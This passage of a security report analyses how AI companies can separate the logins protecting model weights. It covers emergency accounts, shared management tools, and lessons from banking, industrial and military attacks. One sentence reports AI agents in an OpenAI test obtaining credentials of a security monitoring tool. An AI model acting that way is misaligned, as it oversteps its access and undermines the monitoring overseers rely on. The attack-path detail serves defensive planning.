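Spares don't help if the enclave's login server fails or an administrator's mistake locks everyone out. For those cases, the company can create two emergency accounts directly on a few essential machines, so that the accounts work without the login server. Each account has its own hardware key in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The bags are in safes at different sites, and opening either safe takes two people.

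The accounts should be able to restart and repair the login system but not decrypt or copy weights. Any use should set off an alarm on several people's phones, through a system that neither identity provider controls. The safe needs its own alarm, because an intruder with administrator rights might silence the software alarm. Staff should test both accounts every few months, and replace the key and reseal the bag after each use.

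Custodians also need a way to talk that doesn't depend on corporate accounts. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider searches its victims' Slack, Teams and email for signs that they have noticed the break-in, and often joins their incident response calls. If custodians arranged an emergency login over corporate chat, an intruder could learn when to impersonate one of them.

### Spares and custodians for 50 users

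Suppose 50 people use the enclave, and each carries a main key and has one spare. Assume that a main key has a 10 percent chance per year of getting lost or breaking, and that 1 percent of spares fail when needed. About five people a year would then lose the use of their main key. Without spares, the enclave would have to carry out about five full recoveries a year.

With spares, an owner needs a recovery only if the spare is dead or she loses it too before registering a replacement. If replacement takes two weeks, the chance of losing the spare in that time is 10 percent a year × 14/365, or about 0.4 percent. Adding the 1 percent chance that the spare is dead gives 1.4 percent per loss, so five losses a year lead to one recovery about every 14 years.

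The company also needs unregistered keys in stock. With 5.5 replacements a year, including replacements for failed spares, and deliveries every three months, a stock of five would fall short in about one three-month period in 340. That makes 105 keys in total, plus two for each newcomer. A second spare for everyone would add 50 keys to guard and wouldn't help if a fault affected a whole batch, so buying the spares from a different batch would be more useful.

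Assume each custodian is away on a quarter of working days and has a 2 percent chance per year of coming under an attacker's control, for example through bribery or threats. Assume also that both risks are independent.

| Custodians | Working days when at least two are available | Chance per year that an attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.23% |
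| 5 | 98% | 0.38% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.57% |

Four custodians is a reasonable number. A fifth would make recovery possible on about nine more days a year but raise an attacker's chance of controlling two custodians by nearly two-thirds. Recoveries are rare enough that an engineer can wait a day for a custodian. If a custodian loses both keys, the other three can help. An attacker who controlled two custodians would also have to get through the waiting period without an objection, and would still need a corporate login if the enclave requires one.

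### Irrecoverable keys

At SL5, RAND's "irrecoverable key policy" rules out alternative access and retrieval systems for any key used to encrypt or reach the weights. An attacker therefore has no recovery procedure to exploit and no custodian to bribe for a credential reset or an exception.

Applying the policy to an engineer's login key causes little disruption, because her colleagues can still reach the weights. A company could close her account and enrol her as a new user, with the same checks and approvals as any newcomer. If enrolment is as strict as it should be, this differs little from the recovery procedure above, except that she does not keep her old permissions. A strict assessor might still call re-enrolment alternative access, since RAND does not discuss the case.

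Under a no-recovery policy, losing the key that decrypts the weights could mean losing the model. A saboteur could also destroy a model by destroying its key. Even with the 3-of-5 split described earlier, the company had a 0.12 percent chance per year of locking itself out.

A company can reduce that risk without a recovery system by storing a second copy of the weights at another site, encrypted with a different key and entrusted to different custodians. If the loss of one key is independent of the loss of the other, the chance of losing both in the same year is about one in 750,000. However, the chance that an attacker obtains at least one key roughly doubles, from 0.008 to 0.016 percent, and the second site needs as much protection as the first.

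That is a good trade for a model the company could not afford to retrain. Below SL5, in-person recovery is more sensible for logins, and irrecoverable decryption keys are optional. A company that adopts them should first prove that its custodians can open the second copy by having them decrypt it inside the enclave.

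## Can shared management tools defeat the separation?

Large companies manage thousands of machines through a few tools, whose administrators usually log in with corporate accounts. If those tools also manage the weight enclave, corporate administrators control the servers that its separate directory runs on. An attacker who controls the corporate identity provider can then act as one of those administrators and install software on the server that checks engineers' security keys. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key or get a replacement from the custodians.

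### What the tools can do

Many management tools work through an agent, a small program on each machine that runs commands from a central console. The agent usually has full rights over the machine because it needs them to install software or change settings. Azure Arc, for example, lets a company manage its own servers from Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Security overview for Azure Arc-enabled servers*, the only way to send the agent a command is to act on the server's record in that cloud. Cloud permissions therefore determine who controls the server, even if it is in the company's own building.

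| Tool | What its administrators can typically do |
|---|---|
| Device management | Install software on a laptop or phone, change its security settings or erase it |
| Software deployment | Run a program of their choice on every server connected to the console |
| Virtualization hosts | Copy the disk of any virtual machine, alter the machine or switch it off |
| Backup | Read everything the tool copies, and restore an old or altered version |
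| Endpoint security agents | Inspect files, run commands during an investigation and cut a machine off from the network |
| Monitoring | Use any administrator passwords the tool stores for collecting data |
| Build pipelines | Change the code that goes into the company's programs |
| Secrets stores | Read or replace the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to each other |
| Hardware management controllers | Restart a server and choose what software it starts from |

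Device management can also affect logins directly. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* points out that Intune, Microsoft's device management service, reports which devices are healthy, and that Entra ID uses those reports to allow or block logins. An Intune administrator could lock out staff by changing the definition of a healthy device.

Virtualization is probably the most powerful layer on the list, and Microsoft counts privileged access to it as control-plane access. Each physical host runs many virtual machines, and one console manages all the hosts. *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's security firm Mandiant, warns that control of the console for VMware's vSphere software makes a company's administrative tiers irrelevant. Control of the console gives access to every virtual disk, regardless of the permissions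 inside the virtual machine. Many companies also run their directory servers as virtual machines under a console that uses the same directory for its logins. An attacker who takes over either the directory or the console can then control both.

Security tools need the same scrutiny as the machines they protect. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

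Hardware management controllers are easy to overlook. Each is a small computer on a server's circuit board that works even when the server is off. It has its own network connection and passwords. A data-center team may run the controllers for every server in a building, including those in the enclave, without having an account in the enclave.

### Drawing the arrows

Defenders look for these problems by mapping which accounts, groups, machines and tools can control which others. The clean source principle assumes that if A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C, so the company has to check whether any chain of control leads from a corporate account to the enclave.

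It is easiest to work backwards:

1. List the machines that store or load the weights.
2. Add everything that has an arrow to something on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.
4. Check the finished list for corporate accounts and systems.

A computer can trace chains of control through thousands of points almost instantly, but finding all the links takes much longer. Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler distinguish explicit rights, such as permission to add members to a group, from implicit control. A program can read explicit rights from a directory, but no directory records that a contractor replaces the enclave's broken disks. *AD Azure Core Security Principles* (2019), a set of training slides from the German security conference TROOPERS, suggests looking for control in the hardware, the installation media, the configuration and daily operations.

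If changing a server takes two administrators, the arrow starts from the pair. If both log in through the corporate identity provider, another arrow starts from there. The team should draw any arrow it is unsure about, because a missing arrow can hide a route to the weights, while investigating an unnecessary one takes an afternoon.

### How two arrows undo a second login

Suppose an AI company gives its enclave a separate directory, hardware keys and login server. Someone then enrols the login server in corporate device management so that it gets updates on time. The map now contains this chain:

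corporate identity provider → device-management console → enclave login server → machines that hold the weights

The first arrow exists because the console's administrators use corporate accounts, and the second because of the enrolment. Together, they let whoever controls the corporate provider change the software that checks the engineers' keys. The last arrow is part of the design, since the machines have to trust the enclave's login server.

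With the failure rates assumed earlier, the enrolment raises the yearly risk from 2 to 6.9 percent for an enclave that accepts only its own login, the same risk as if it accepted either login. If the enclave requires both logins, the risk rises from 0.1 to 5 percent, because a corporate break-in then defeats both.

The search also identifies people who have a route to the weights but don't appear in the enclave's directory. If 12 employees administer the console, 6 administer the corporate provider, and 40 help desk staff can reset a console administrator's credentials, there are 58 such people.

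Taking the login server out of device management breaks the chain. The team should then run the search again, because there may be another. For instance, if the engineers' workstations are still enrolled, a chain runs from the console to a workstation, then through an engineer's session to the weights.

### Attacks through monitoring and virtualization software

In 2020, software updates for Orion, a network monitoring product made by SolarWinds, carried malware. Hackers had got into the company's build system and added their code before SolarWinds signed the updates, so customers' machines found a valid signature. SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House later said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

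The hackers could get from SolarWinds' build system to a customer's Orion server, and from there to every machine for which Orion held an administrator password. An enclave with a separate login would still have been exposed if it shared that Orion server. But the malware needed an internet connection to receive commands, so the hackers could not have controlled it on a server with no outside connection.

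Attackers made heavy use of virtualization consoles in 2025. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes a campaign against retailers, airlines and insurers by a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider. After its usual calls to help desks, the group gained control of the corporate directory and used it to enter the console, where it could steal data and deploy ransomware. It needed no software flaw because the consoles accepted directory accounts. That September, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found a virtual machine that it believes the same group had created in a victim's environment. The map should therefore also include permission to create machines.

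State hackers have used the same layer for espionage. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cybersecurity agency, attributes long-term intrusions into vSphere to hackers working for the Chinese state. Most of the known victims were government bodies and IT companies. At one victim, the hackers kept access from April 2024 until at least September 3, 2025, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*. They had malware on the virtualization console. They also reached two directory servers and exported keys from the server that handled federated logins.

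The passage doesn't show that the hackers reached the directory through the console, so the case is better evidence of how long such an intrusion can last. Carrera blames weak architecture and poor visibility, not a flaw in VMware's products. The console and its hosts don't support ordinary endpoint security agents, so a company that relies on those agents can't see what happens there.

Carrera recommends encrypting the most sensitive virtual machines with keys from a separate key server, and letting only an emergency account copy those machines. Encryption protects a copied disk but not weights in use, so an enclave should also have its own hosts and console. Mandiant also recommends connecting the console to an identity provider that supports phishing-resistant MFA. This is good advice for most companies, but connecting an enclave's console to the corporate provider would make the enclave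 depend on corporate sign-on again.

### The attack on Stryker

On March 11, 2026, attackers erased data from thousands of devices at Stryker, a US medical equipment maker with about 56,000 employees. Handala, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that day, citing an anonymous source, that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send an ordinary remote-wipe command. The security firm SOCRadar cites another unnamed source who put the total at nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. It also cites reports that the attackers took over one administrator's account and created another with the highest privileges, but notes that Stryker had not confirmed the full sequence.

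Stryker at first found no sign of malware, but its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on March 23 that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, but its use means that the management console was not the intruders' only tool.

The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks. The company was fully operational again by April 9, MassDevice reports. First-quarter sales still grew 2.6 percent to $6 billion, according to Healthcare Dive, but the chief executive said the attack had a big impact on the results. Stryker did not give a total for the lost sales. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company expected no material effect on its full-year earnings.

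Some staff also lost their means of logging in. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes a post by someone who could no longer open many accounts because their login codes came from the wiped phone.

These attackers wanted to destroy data, but a thief who wanted to go unnoticed could have used the same access, because a console that can erase a machine can usually also install software on it. An enclave that enrolled its workstations in such a console would risk both destruction and theft.

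Several of Stryker's products kept working because they ran on separate systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds. One of them, a hospital communication service called Vocera Ease, used Entra ID for its logins. Stryker said this component was outside the attack's path. This is some evidence that separate infrastructure helps, but little evidence about whether shared logins are safe, since the attackers may never have tried to use them.

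A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organizations to give each Intune administrator as few rights as possible, require phishing-resistant MFA, and have a second administrator approve sensitive changes. The last measure helps much less if the attacker can create administrator accounts, as the reports about Stryker suggest this one could.

### Remedies and what they hide

The easiest remedy is to remove tools the enclave doesn't need. TrustedSec's *Limiting Domain Controller Attack Surface* recommends reviewing all the software on directory servers once a year, and warns that one faulty program could bring down every server that runs it. A yearly review of this kind would also suit an enclave.

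If the enclave needs a tool, the company can run a second copy with its own console and administrators. This adds to the cost of the second system, although some duplicates can be simple. TrustedSec suggests using Microsoft's basic update server for Tier 0 machines instead of a second full patching system, but notes that Microsoft is phasing out the update server.

With duplicate tools, the corporate security team no longer sees the enclave's machines in its own console. When it learns of new malware, it can search 5,000 laptops in minutes but has to ask enclave staff to search the enclave's machines. Petri warns that a team that monitors device management and logins separately may miss an attack that involves both. Monitoring the corporate and enclave environments separately carries the same risk.

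One-way log export restores some of that view. The enclave sends its records to the corporate team over a link that carries nothing back, ideally using hardware at the enclave's end that can only transmit. Analysts can read the records but can't fetch a suspicious file or run a command on the machine. If they see something alarming, they have to phone someone with an enclave account, even in the middle of the night. The company can safely give them a switch that cuts the enclave's outside connections, because cutting them doesn't give anyone access.

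An intruder could also smuggle the weights out by hiding pieces of the file in the logs. RAND's suggested cap on total output, less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, would limit an enclave with a terabyte of weights to about 27 megabytes a day, or about 55,000 records of 500 bytes each. That is plenty for the logins of 80 people, but if the enclave has 1,000 machines, each can send only 55 records a day, and a busy server may write thousands. The enclave would have to keep the full logs inside and export only logins, alerts and summaries. Analysts outside would then miss any early sign of an intrusion that the enclave's own filters had not selected.

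If enclave staff fetch, check and test updates themselves, nobody outside can push software onto the enclave's machines. But the corporate team can't push an urgent fix either, and it won't know whether the enclave has installed one unless enclave staff report it.

Checking signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds malware. Delaying updates by a few weeks would not have either, because the affected updates first went out in March 2020 and the attack became public only in December. A better check for the company's own code is to have two teams build each program from the same source on separate systems. If the results differ, the enclave rejects the update. An attacker would then have to take over both build systems or get a malicious change to the source code past its reviewers. Outside vendors seldom share their source code, so this check rarely works for their software. The enclave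 should run as little of that software as possible and block its internet access, even though some vendors will then be unable to diagnose faults or warn of an attack.

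## What happened when banks and industrial plants were told to separate?

Banks and industrial plants have had rules about separate logins for years. Swift, the cooperative that runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, requires its users to shield their payment systems from the rest of their networks. Standards for power stations, pipelines and factories give similar advice about the computers that run physical equipment. Thousands of organizations have tried to follow these rules, and intruders have attacked some of the systems they set up.

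### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves used the Swift system of Bangladesh's central bank to request about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Other banks stopped or returned most of the money, but Bangladesh lost about $81 million. The requests looked genuine because the thieves had obtained the central bank's local Swift credentials, as the consultancy Elevate Consult notes.

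The attackers started from ordinary office computers. A police investigator in Bangladesh later said the bank had no firewall and had connected its Swift machines with cheap second-hand switches. Very little therefore separated an infected office computer from the payment terminals.

A separate directory alone might not have prevented the theft. Once the thieves could reach an operator's computer, they could have captured a password there, regardless of which directory had issued it. Swift's response, the Customer Security Programme, therefore sets rules for networks and computers as well as logins.

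### What Swift asks of a bank's login

The programme centres on a "secure zone" for the machines that run Swift software and the hardware that stores its keys. IBM's *Environment protection*, part of the documentation for its Swift payment software, describes a zone that only a few authorized users can access and that exchanges data only with back-office applications and logging systems. A weight enclave has a similar design.

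Swift gives each control a short statement, followed by guidelines on how to meet it. The 2026 edition has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte. The secure zone is mandatory. In its statement for that control in the 2025 edition, Swift writes that a separated zone "safeguards the user's Swift infrastructure" from attacks on the wider company, but does not mention directories.

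In the 2022 edition of its guidelines, which the compliance service Securitm reproduces, Swift advises banks to give the zone its own login system instead of relying on the one that the rest of the company uses. The zone's machines can, for example, belong to their own directory instead of the corporate one. A bank must have a secure zone, but a separate directory is only the recommended way to protect it, because the text about logins is in the guidelines. Swift warns assessors never to treat the guidelines as an "audit checklist", because every bank's setup differs.

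Outside specialists also read the mandatory statement as only partly about directories. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches Swift's statements with a general catalog of security controls. One of those controls gives an enclave its own directory, update service and other IT services, and the mapping scores its overlap with the mandatory statement at 5 out of 10.

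The guidelines do allow a login service outside the zone if it is in another zone with similar protection, or if it only filters connections at the boundary and something inside the zone checks users again. The second arrangement amounts to requiring both logins, which did best in the earlier calculation of break-in risks.

Swift also lets banks with mature security programs propose alternatives, including keeping the corporate login. Such a bank would need many other defenses, such as one-way trust, tight control of administrators and constant monitoring. It would also have to make sure that a compromise of any shared service could not compromise the zone. It could hardly do that if the corporate login were the only check on users.

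Other guidelines cover links that are easy to miss. Administrators should not log in to the zone's firewalls through the corporate system, since anyone who controls a firewall can open it. Shared tools for patching, storage and networking should not keep the zone's passwords, even encrypted, anywhere less protected than the zone.

Swift is more lenient in two ways than a company protecting model weights should be. It lets bank staff enter the zone from an ordinary office computer through a jump server, a locked-down machine that relays their session. This exposes the zone to malware on the office computer. Swift also lets a bank put its Swift systems in a larger existing zone, such as one for all its production systems. If that zone has 500 servers and 200 administrators, its directory is no longer small or easy to monitor.

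### Whether banks complied, and whether it helped

Every user must declare its compliance to Swift once a year. By the first deadline, at the end of 2017, 89 percent of customers had done so, according to Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards*, although they did not yet have to comply in full. In 2021 the figure was again 89 percent, and these customers accounted for more than 99 percent of Swift's traffic. Over 94 percent of them, or about 84 percent of all customers, had submitted an independent assessment, which Swift required for the first time that year. The assessors can be a bank's own staff if they are independent.

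The share of traffic is a poor measure of the remaining risk. Swift connects more than 11,000 institutions, so the 11 percent that made no declaration would be roughly 1,200. They send few messages, but thieves look for weak security and may target a small bank that has it.

Thefts continued after 2016. In October 2017, hackers tried to send about $60 million out of Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan, which recovered nearly all of it. Banco de Chile lost about $10 million in May 2018, five months after the first deadline. The programme did not end such thefts, and these cases are too few to show whether it made them rarer. Even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to separate logins, because Swift introduced many controls at once and the North Korean hackers whom US officials blame for the Bangladesh theft turned increasingly to cryptocurrency exchanges.

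The totals also combine banks that gave the zone its own directory with banks that chose an alternative. They are better evidence that a central body can get thousands of organizations to adopt and check a security baseline. Swift has unusual leverage because banks depend on its network and it can tell supervisors which banks fail to attest. New controls also start as advisory, and users have up to 18 months to prepare for each year's changes, according to Swift's *Understand Controls*. No comparable body can cut off an AI company for keeping its weights behind the corporate login.

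### Why plants are advised to have their own domain

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and circuit breakers. Many control-room computers run Windows, and a plant can join them to a domain, a group of computers that share one Active Directory database. The simplest choice is the office's existing domain.

That choice gives office administrators, and anyone who impersonates them, power over the control room. It can also disrupt the plant without an attacker. An update policy that restarts office laptops overnight could restart an operator's screen while a turbine is running. If the only login server is on the office side, a broken network link could prevent engineers from logging in during an emergency.

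NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists separate login systems and credentials for office and OT users among the ways to restrict access to a control network. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on industrial security, has companies group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every link between them. A plant could apply this to its directory, but zoning alone does not determine who should run the login server. *Is Your OT Network Truly Secure?*, an ISA guest article, calls a single domain across office and plant a risky bet.

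Many plants share a domain with their offices anyway. The security firm SEQRED finds this in one of every three OT security projects it carries out. Its clients may differ from other plants, and it sells help with the problem, but reliable figures for whole industries are scarce. SEQRED explains convincingly that plants want to manage accounts in one place instead of keeping a separate set on every control-room computer.

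A plant that cannot afford a second domain can still give staff different accounts for office and control systems. Separate accounts help against stolen office passwords but not against an attacker who controls the shared domain. The same is true of separate administrator accounts in one corporate directory.

### Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for several hours. They had used infected email attachments to break into the companies' office networks, where they stole employees' credentials. Some of those credentials worked for remote access to the control networks, which did not require a second factor. The attackers logged in and opened circuit breakers with the operators' own software.

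This is the strongest case for separate credentials in either industry, because office passwords gave direct access to the control network. But the attackers had been inside for months, so separate passwords typed on infected office computers would not have been enough without a second factor.

In May 2021, ransomware struck the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The criminals got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. Colonial had no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's control network, but it shut the pipeline down for about five days, partly to keep the malware from spreading there.

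Whatever separation Colonial had did not prevent the outage. After a break-in on the office side, managers need to know within hours whether the barrier held, and they can't learn that from a diagram of the intended design. An AI company would face the same decision about its enclave. It could first cut the enclave's outside connections, then check the enclave's own login records. If a recent test had shown that corporate accounts couldn't open anything inside, it could probably reconnect the same day. But nobody could trust the login records if they were readable only through the corporate login.

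### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, ten years after the Ukrainian blackout, attackers tried to sabotage energy sites across Poland during cold, snowy weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

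Each wind or solar farm had a firewall that also let staff connect remotely. The firewall was reachable from the internet and let users log in with accounts stored on the device, without MFA. The attackers erased the firewalls' logs, so investigators could not establish exactly how they got in. Some of the firewalls had previously had serious software flaws. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. If these farms did so, one captured account could have given the attackers access to many of them.

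No corporate directory authenticated those accounts, so each site nominally had its own login. Reused passwords would have linked the sites as effectively as a shared directory, without the central monitoring a directory offers. An AI company could make the same mistake if engineers chose the same PIN or password for both systems, or if an installer left one administrator password on every machine in the enclave.

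Many farms had also divided their networks into segments, but this did not stop the attackers, who had administrator rights on the firewall that enforced the divisions. They then damaged the equipment behind it, much of which still had its factory password. They installed corrupted software on some controllers and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating electricity, but their grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

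The control-room computers offer something close to a controlled comparison. Some had the default administrator password set during installation, and the attackers logged in to these and used some of them to destroy data. Where a computer had a different password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* contains advice from CISA and the US Energy Department that operators should change default passwords immediately and require suppliers to enforce such changes in future.

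The large heating plant did have a central directory, and the attackers took it over. Intruders had reached one of its directory servers by the spring of 2025, and in July they copied the entire account database. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group returned late in the year. On December 29, the attackers used the directory's tool for distributing settings to send data-wiping software to the plant's computers. It was running on more than 100 machines when endpoint security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it.

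The intruders had opened files on other systems from that directory server, and many of those systems had "scada" in their names, a term for software that supervises industrial equipment. This suggests that one domain's credentials also worked on control systems, although CERT Polska does not describe how the plant had divided its domains. The case is a warning about shared directories, but monitoring stopped the attack through a centrally managed agent, the kind of tool that can itself defeat separation. A plant with two domains and no monitoring might have fared worse.

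The attackers also tried stolen passwords on cloud accounts outside the plant's network and downloaded emails and files about control systems and plans to modernize them. A separate login would not protect such documents. An AI company that discusses its enclave's layout, suppliers and maintenance schedule in corporate chat gives an intruder the same kind of help.

### A route that nobody had counted

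A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came under attack the same morning. Its staff were having maintenance done and at first blamed the contractor's engineers when a turbine stopped. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs what had happened:

1. From a hacked firewall at a wind farm, the attackers logged in to a cellular router. The installer had changed its default password, and investigators don't know how the attackers got the new one.
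2. The router's SIM card connected it to a private mobile data network that the local grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other.
3. The attackers searched this network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They used it to enter the plant's control network.
4. They explored for about a week, then stopped three industrial controllers and locked them with a password. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

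The plant's staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The attackers had also tried twice to log in to the heating plant's own firewall and failed. A separate directory for the plant would have made no difference, because the successful route did not pass through any directory. The grid operator had required sites to send control data over a serial link, which made it harder to attack the operator's own systems from a hacked site. The wind farm complied, but nobody had set any rules for the router's administration page.

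CERT Polska found that other Polish organizations commonly had the same network setting, and it believes the setting is widespread abroad. It advises plants to treat a private mobile network they cannot inspect as no more trustworthy than the internet. A company with a weight enclave should treat any connection installed by a landlord or supplier the same way, such as a modem in a cooling unit or a power meter that reports to the utility. The company should include these devices when it maps everything that can reach the machines holding the weights, even though no employee logs in through them.

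CERT Polska links the attacks to a group that specialists associate with Russia's security service, the FSB. Other firms suspect Sandworm, another Russian group, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. Either group is the kind of attacker that SL4 should stop, but the attackers relied largely on default passwords and logins without a second factor.

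### How far these precedents fit an AI company

Banks and plants protect systems that do the same job every day. A weight enclave may also do the same job every day, but much of the work on weights is research.

| | Bank's secure zone | Plant's control network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to cross the boundary | Payment messages in set formats | Measurements and commands in set formats | Code, data and results; for a finished model, questions and answers |
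| How often the software changes | At planned updates | Sometimes not for years | Every day, where researchers work |
| Whether the harm is reversible | Sometimes, if another bank stops the payment | Often, from backups, unless equipment breaks | No, once a copy has left |
| What happens if staff are locked out | Payments wait | People may be in danger | Research waits, or a service goes down |

The case for separation is stronger for weights than for payments because nobody can recall a stolen model. In the Bangladesh theft, other banks caught more than 90 percent of the money after the thieves had defeated the login. A lockout also does less harm at an AI company than at a plant, so the company can refuse a doubtful login in circumstances where a plant might have to let an operator in.

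The pace of change weakens the comparison much more. Swift tells banks to keep development systems out of the secure zone and off its network. Banks can do this because their programmers can write software without live payments, but an interpretability researcher needs the actual weights. Her experiment is also often a program nobody has run before.

A bank that runs 20 products in its zone and updates each one monthly has 240 changes a year to check. If 50 researchers each run five new versions of their code a day, the enclave receives 62,500 versions over 250 working days. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 15,000 hours, the full-time work of about nine people. The company will probably have software check most of the code, and an attacker can study what that software misses.

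A separate login doesn't stop an authorized researcher from unknowingly bringing a malicious code library into the enclave, where it will run with her permissions. An intruder may therefore find it easier to tamper with code she brings in than to impersonate her, so the company also has to restrict what that code can do.

Machines that only serve a finished model to customers need few routes in or out, which makes them much more like a bank's secure zone. A company could put these machines behind a separate identity system first, with rules close to Swift's guidelines, and expect fairly little disruption. The training and research clusters, which often hold the newest models, would be harder to separate.

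## Do classified government networks offer a model?

US government staff do many kinds of work on classified networks, from writing intelligence reports to developing software, so these networks resemble an AI research cluster more closely than a bank's payment zone does. They also separate logins more strictly than Swift asks banks to. Someone at the Department of Defense who uses both the unclassified network, NIPRNet, and the Secret network, SIPRNet, carries a different smart card for each.

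### Separate certificates for each level

The Department of Defense's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023) sets the main rules for unclassified and Secret networks. The NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's IT, share most of the work.

| Network | Usual credential | Who runs the certificate authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, such as NIPRNet | Common Access Card | NSA runs the root, DISA the authorities below it |
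| Secret, such as SIPRNet | SIPRNet token, a second smart card | NSA runs the root and the middle layer, DISA the authorities that issue certificates |
| Networks shared with allies | Coalition credential, valid only there | The Air Force |
| Top Secret intelligence | Credential from the intelligence agencies' own system | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence manages the system |

The Secret hierarchy serves the whole federal government. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy* restricts the hierarchy's certificates to Secret networks and rules out waivers. An agency that cannot meet a requirement must get the policy changed or a new category of certificate created, so that everyone who relies on the certificate can see which rules apply to it. An AI company could handle exceptions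 for its enclave the same way.

On unclassified networks, administrators need a separate physical token for privileged accounts. Those who control a whole domain need one token for that role and another for ordinary servers.

The hierarchies have separate keys, but the NSA and DISA help run both. An official with rights at both levels, or a mistake that one agency made in both systems, could defeat the separation. A company could accept the same compromise and let one team run both of its identity systems, as long as no corporate account gave any rights in the enclave.

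Under a recent Pentagon memo, the primary proof of identity is the certificate, not the card that stores it, according to Federal News Network's *DoD memo's use cases clarify mission impact of new policies* (2026). A company would gain little from issuing two cards if it signed the certificates on both with the same root.

### Issuing and cancelling a token

A new SIPRNet user gets a token as follows:

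1. The user obtains a Secret clearance and shows a need for information on the network.
2. A registration officer checks the user's identity. If the user cannot appear in person, a trusted agent can do the check, but an officer must still approve the request.
3. The officer registers a blank token in a management system, which links its serial number to the user's name, and the system loads the certificates.
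4. The user logs in with the token and a PIN.

If the user loses the token, an officer revokes its certificates. A central repository collects revocation lists from each agency within six hours, and other agencies must fetch them at least every six hours, so a revocation could take up to 12 hours to reach another agency through this repository. A weight enclave with a single directory can disable the account immediately.

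The department also keeps recoverable copies of the private keys that staff use to decrypt messages. This makes sense for an organization that must read its own records after someone leaves, but RAND's SL5 rule for keys that protect weights requires the opposite.

### What crosses between the networks

Classified networks receive personnel records from unclassified ones. *DON Current and Future PKI and PKE Activities*, an early Navy account, describes copying the department's identity database from NIPRNet to SIPRNet. A false record could be copied the same way, but it would not be enough to log in, because a registration officer still has to check the person and issue a token.

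Secret data also crosses unclassified lines in encrypted form, through devices connected to both classified and unclassified networks. The committee requires the keys for the outer layer of encryption to be cryptographically separate from all other keys on the network.

Malware can also cross between separate networks by accident. In 2008, malware on a flash drive spread through both classified and unclassified military networks. Separate login tokens would not have stopped it, because it did not need to log in as anyone. Outsiders also can't tell how often separate credentials have stopped an impostor, since the government would normally classify such records.

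### What auditors found

In 2021, Pentagon testers reported that a manufacturer's vault held about 143,000 SIPRNet tokens, worth $1.4 million, and that nobody could say which parts of the department owned them. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) confirmed the problem in *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Public Key Infrastructure Tokens*. The Army had left 50,000 tokens in the vault and later bought more. Officials had invoices for fewer than half of the 1.14 million tokens in their records of orders from 2017 to 2021.

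This was mostly a waste of money, because a blank token gives no access. The auditors also checked 107 users, all of whom had their tokens. But they chose these users from people in the office that day, so the check didn't test whether staff who leave return theirs.

Poor records of who should have access are a bigger danger. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had not fixed problems from earlier audits and could not ensure that officials kept complete, approved access forms or that users had done their security training. A token can prove who someone is even when nobody can show who approved their access. The DoD's fiscal 2024 audit also found insufficient controls for promptly removing people's access to financial systems, according to Federal News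 Network's *Army expands ICAM capabilities to the tactical edge* (2025).

The token system itself passed, but the system that issues certificates to machines had more serious flaws. *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons and systems testing office, says the certificate system could not withstand attackers of moderate ability in earlier tests. The program fixed all but one of the problems, then went ahead without another operational security test.

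The rollout was slow. The NSA approved the purchase of 25,001 tokens for testing in September 2010, and staff have used tokens on SIPRNet since December 2012. The last parts of the program arrived in September 2024. A company with 80 enclave users would have far fewer tokens to manage and wouldn't need 14 years, but it could easily make the same mistakes with approvals and departing staff.

### Why the Pentagon is also joining systems together

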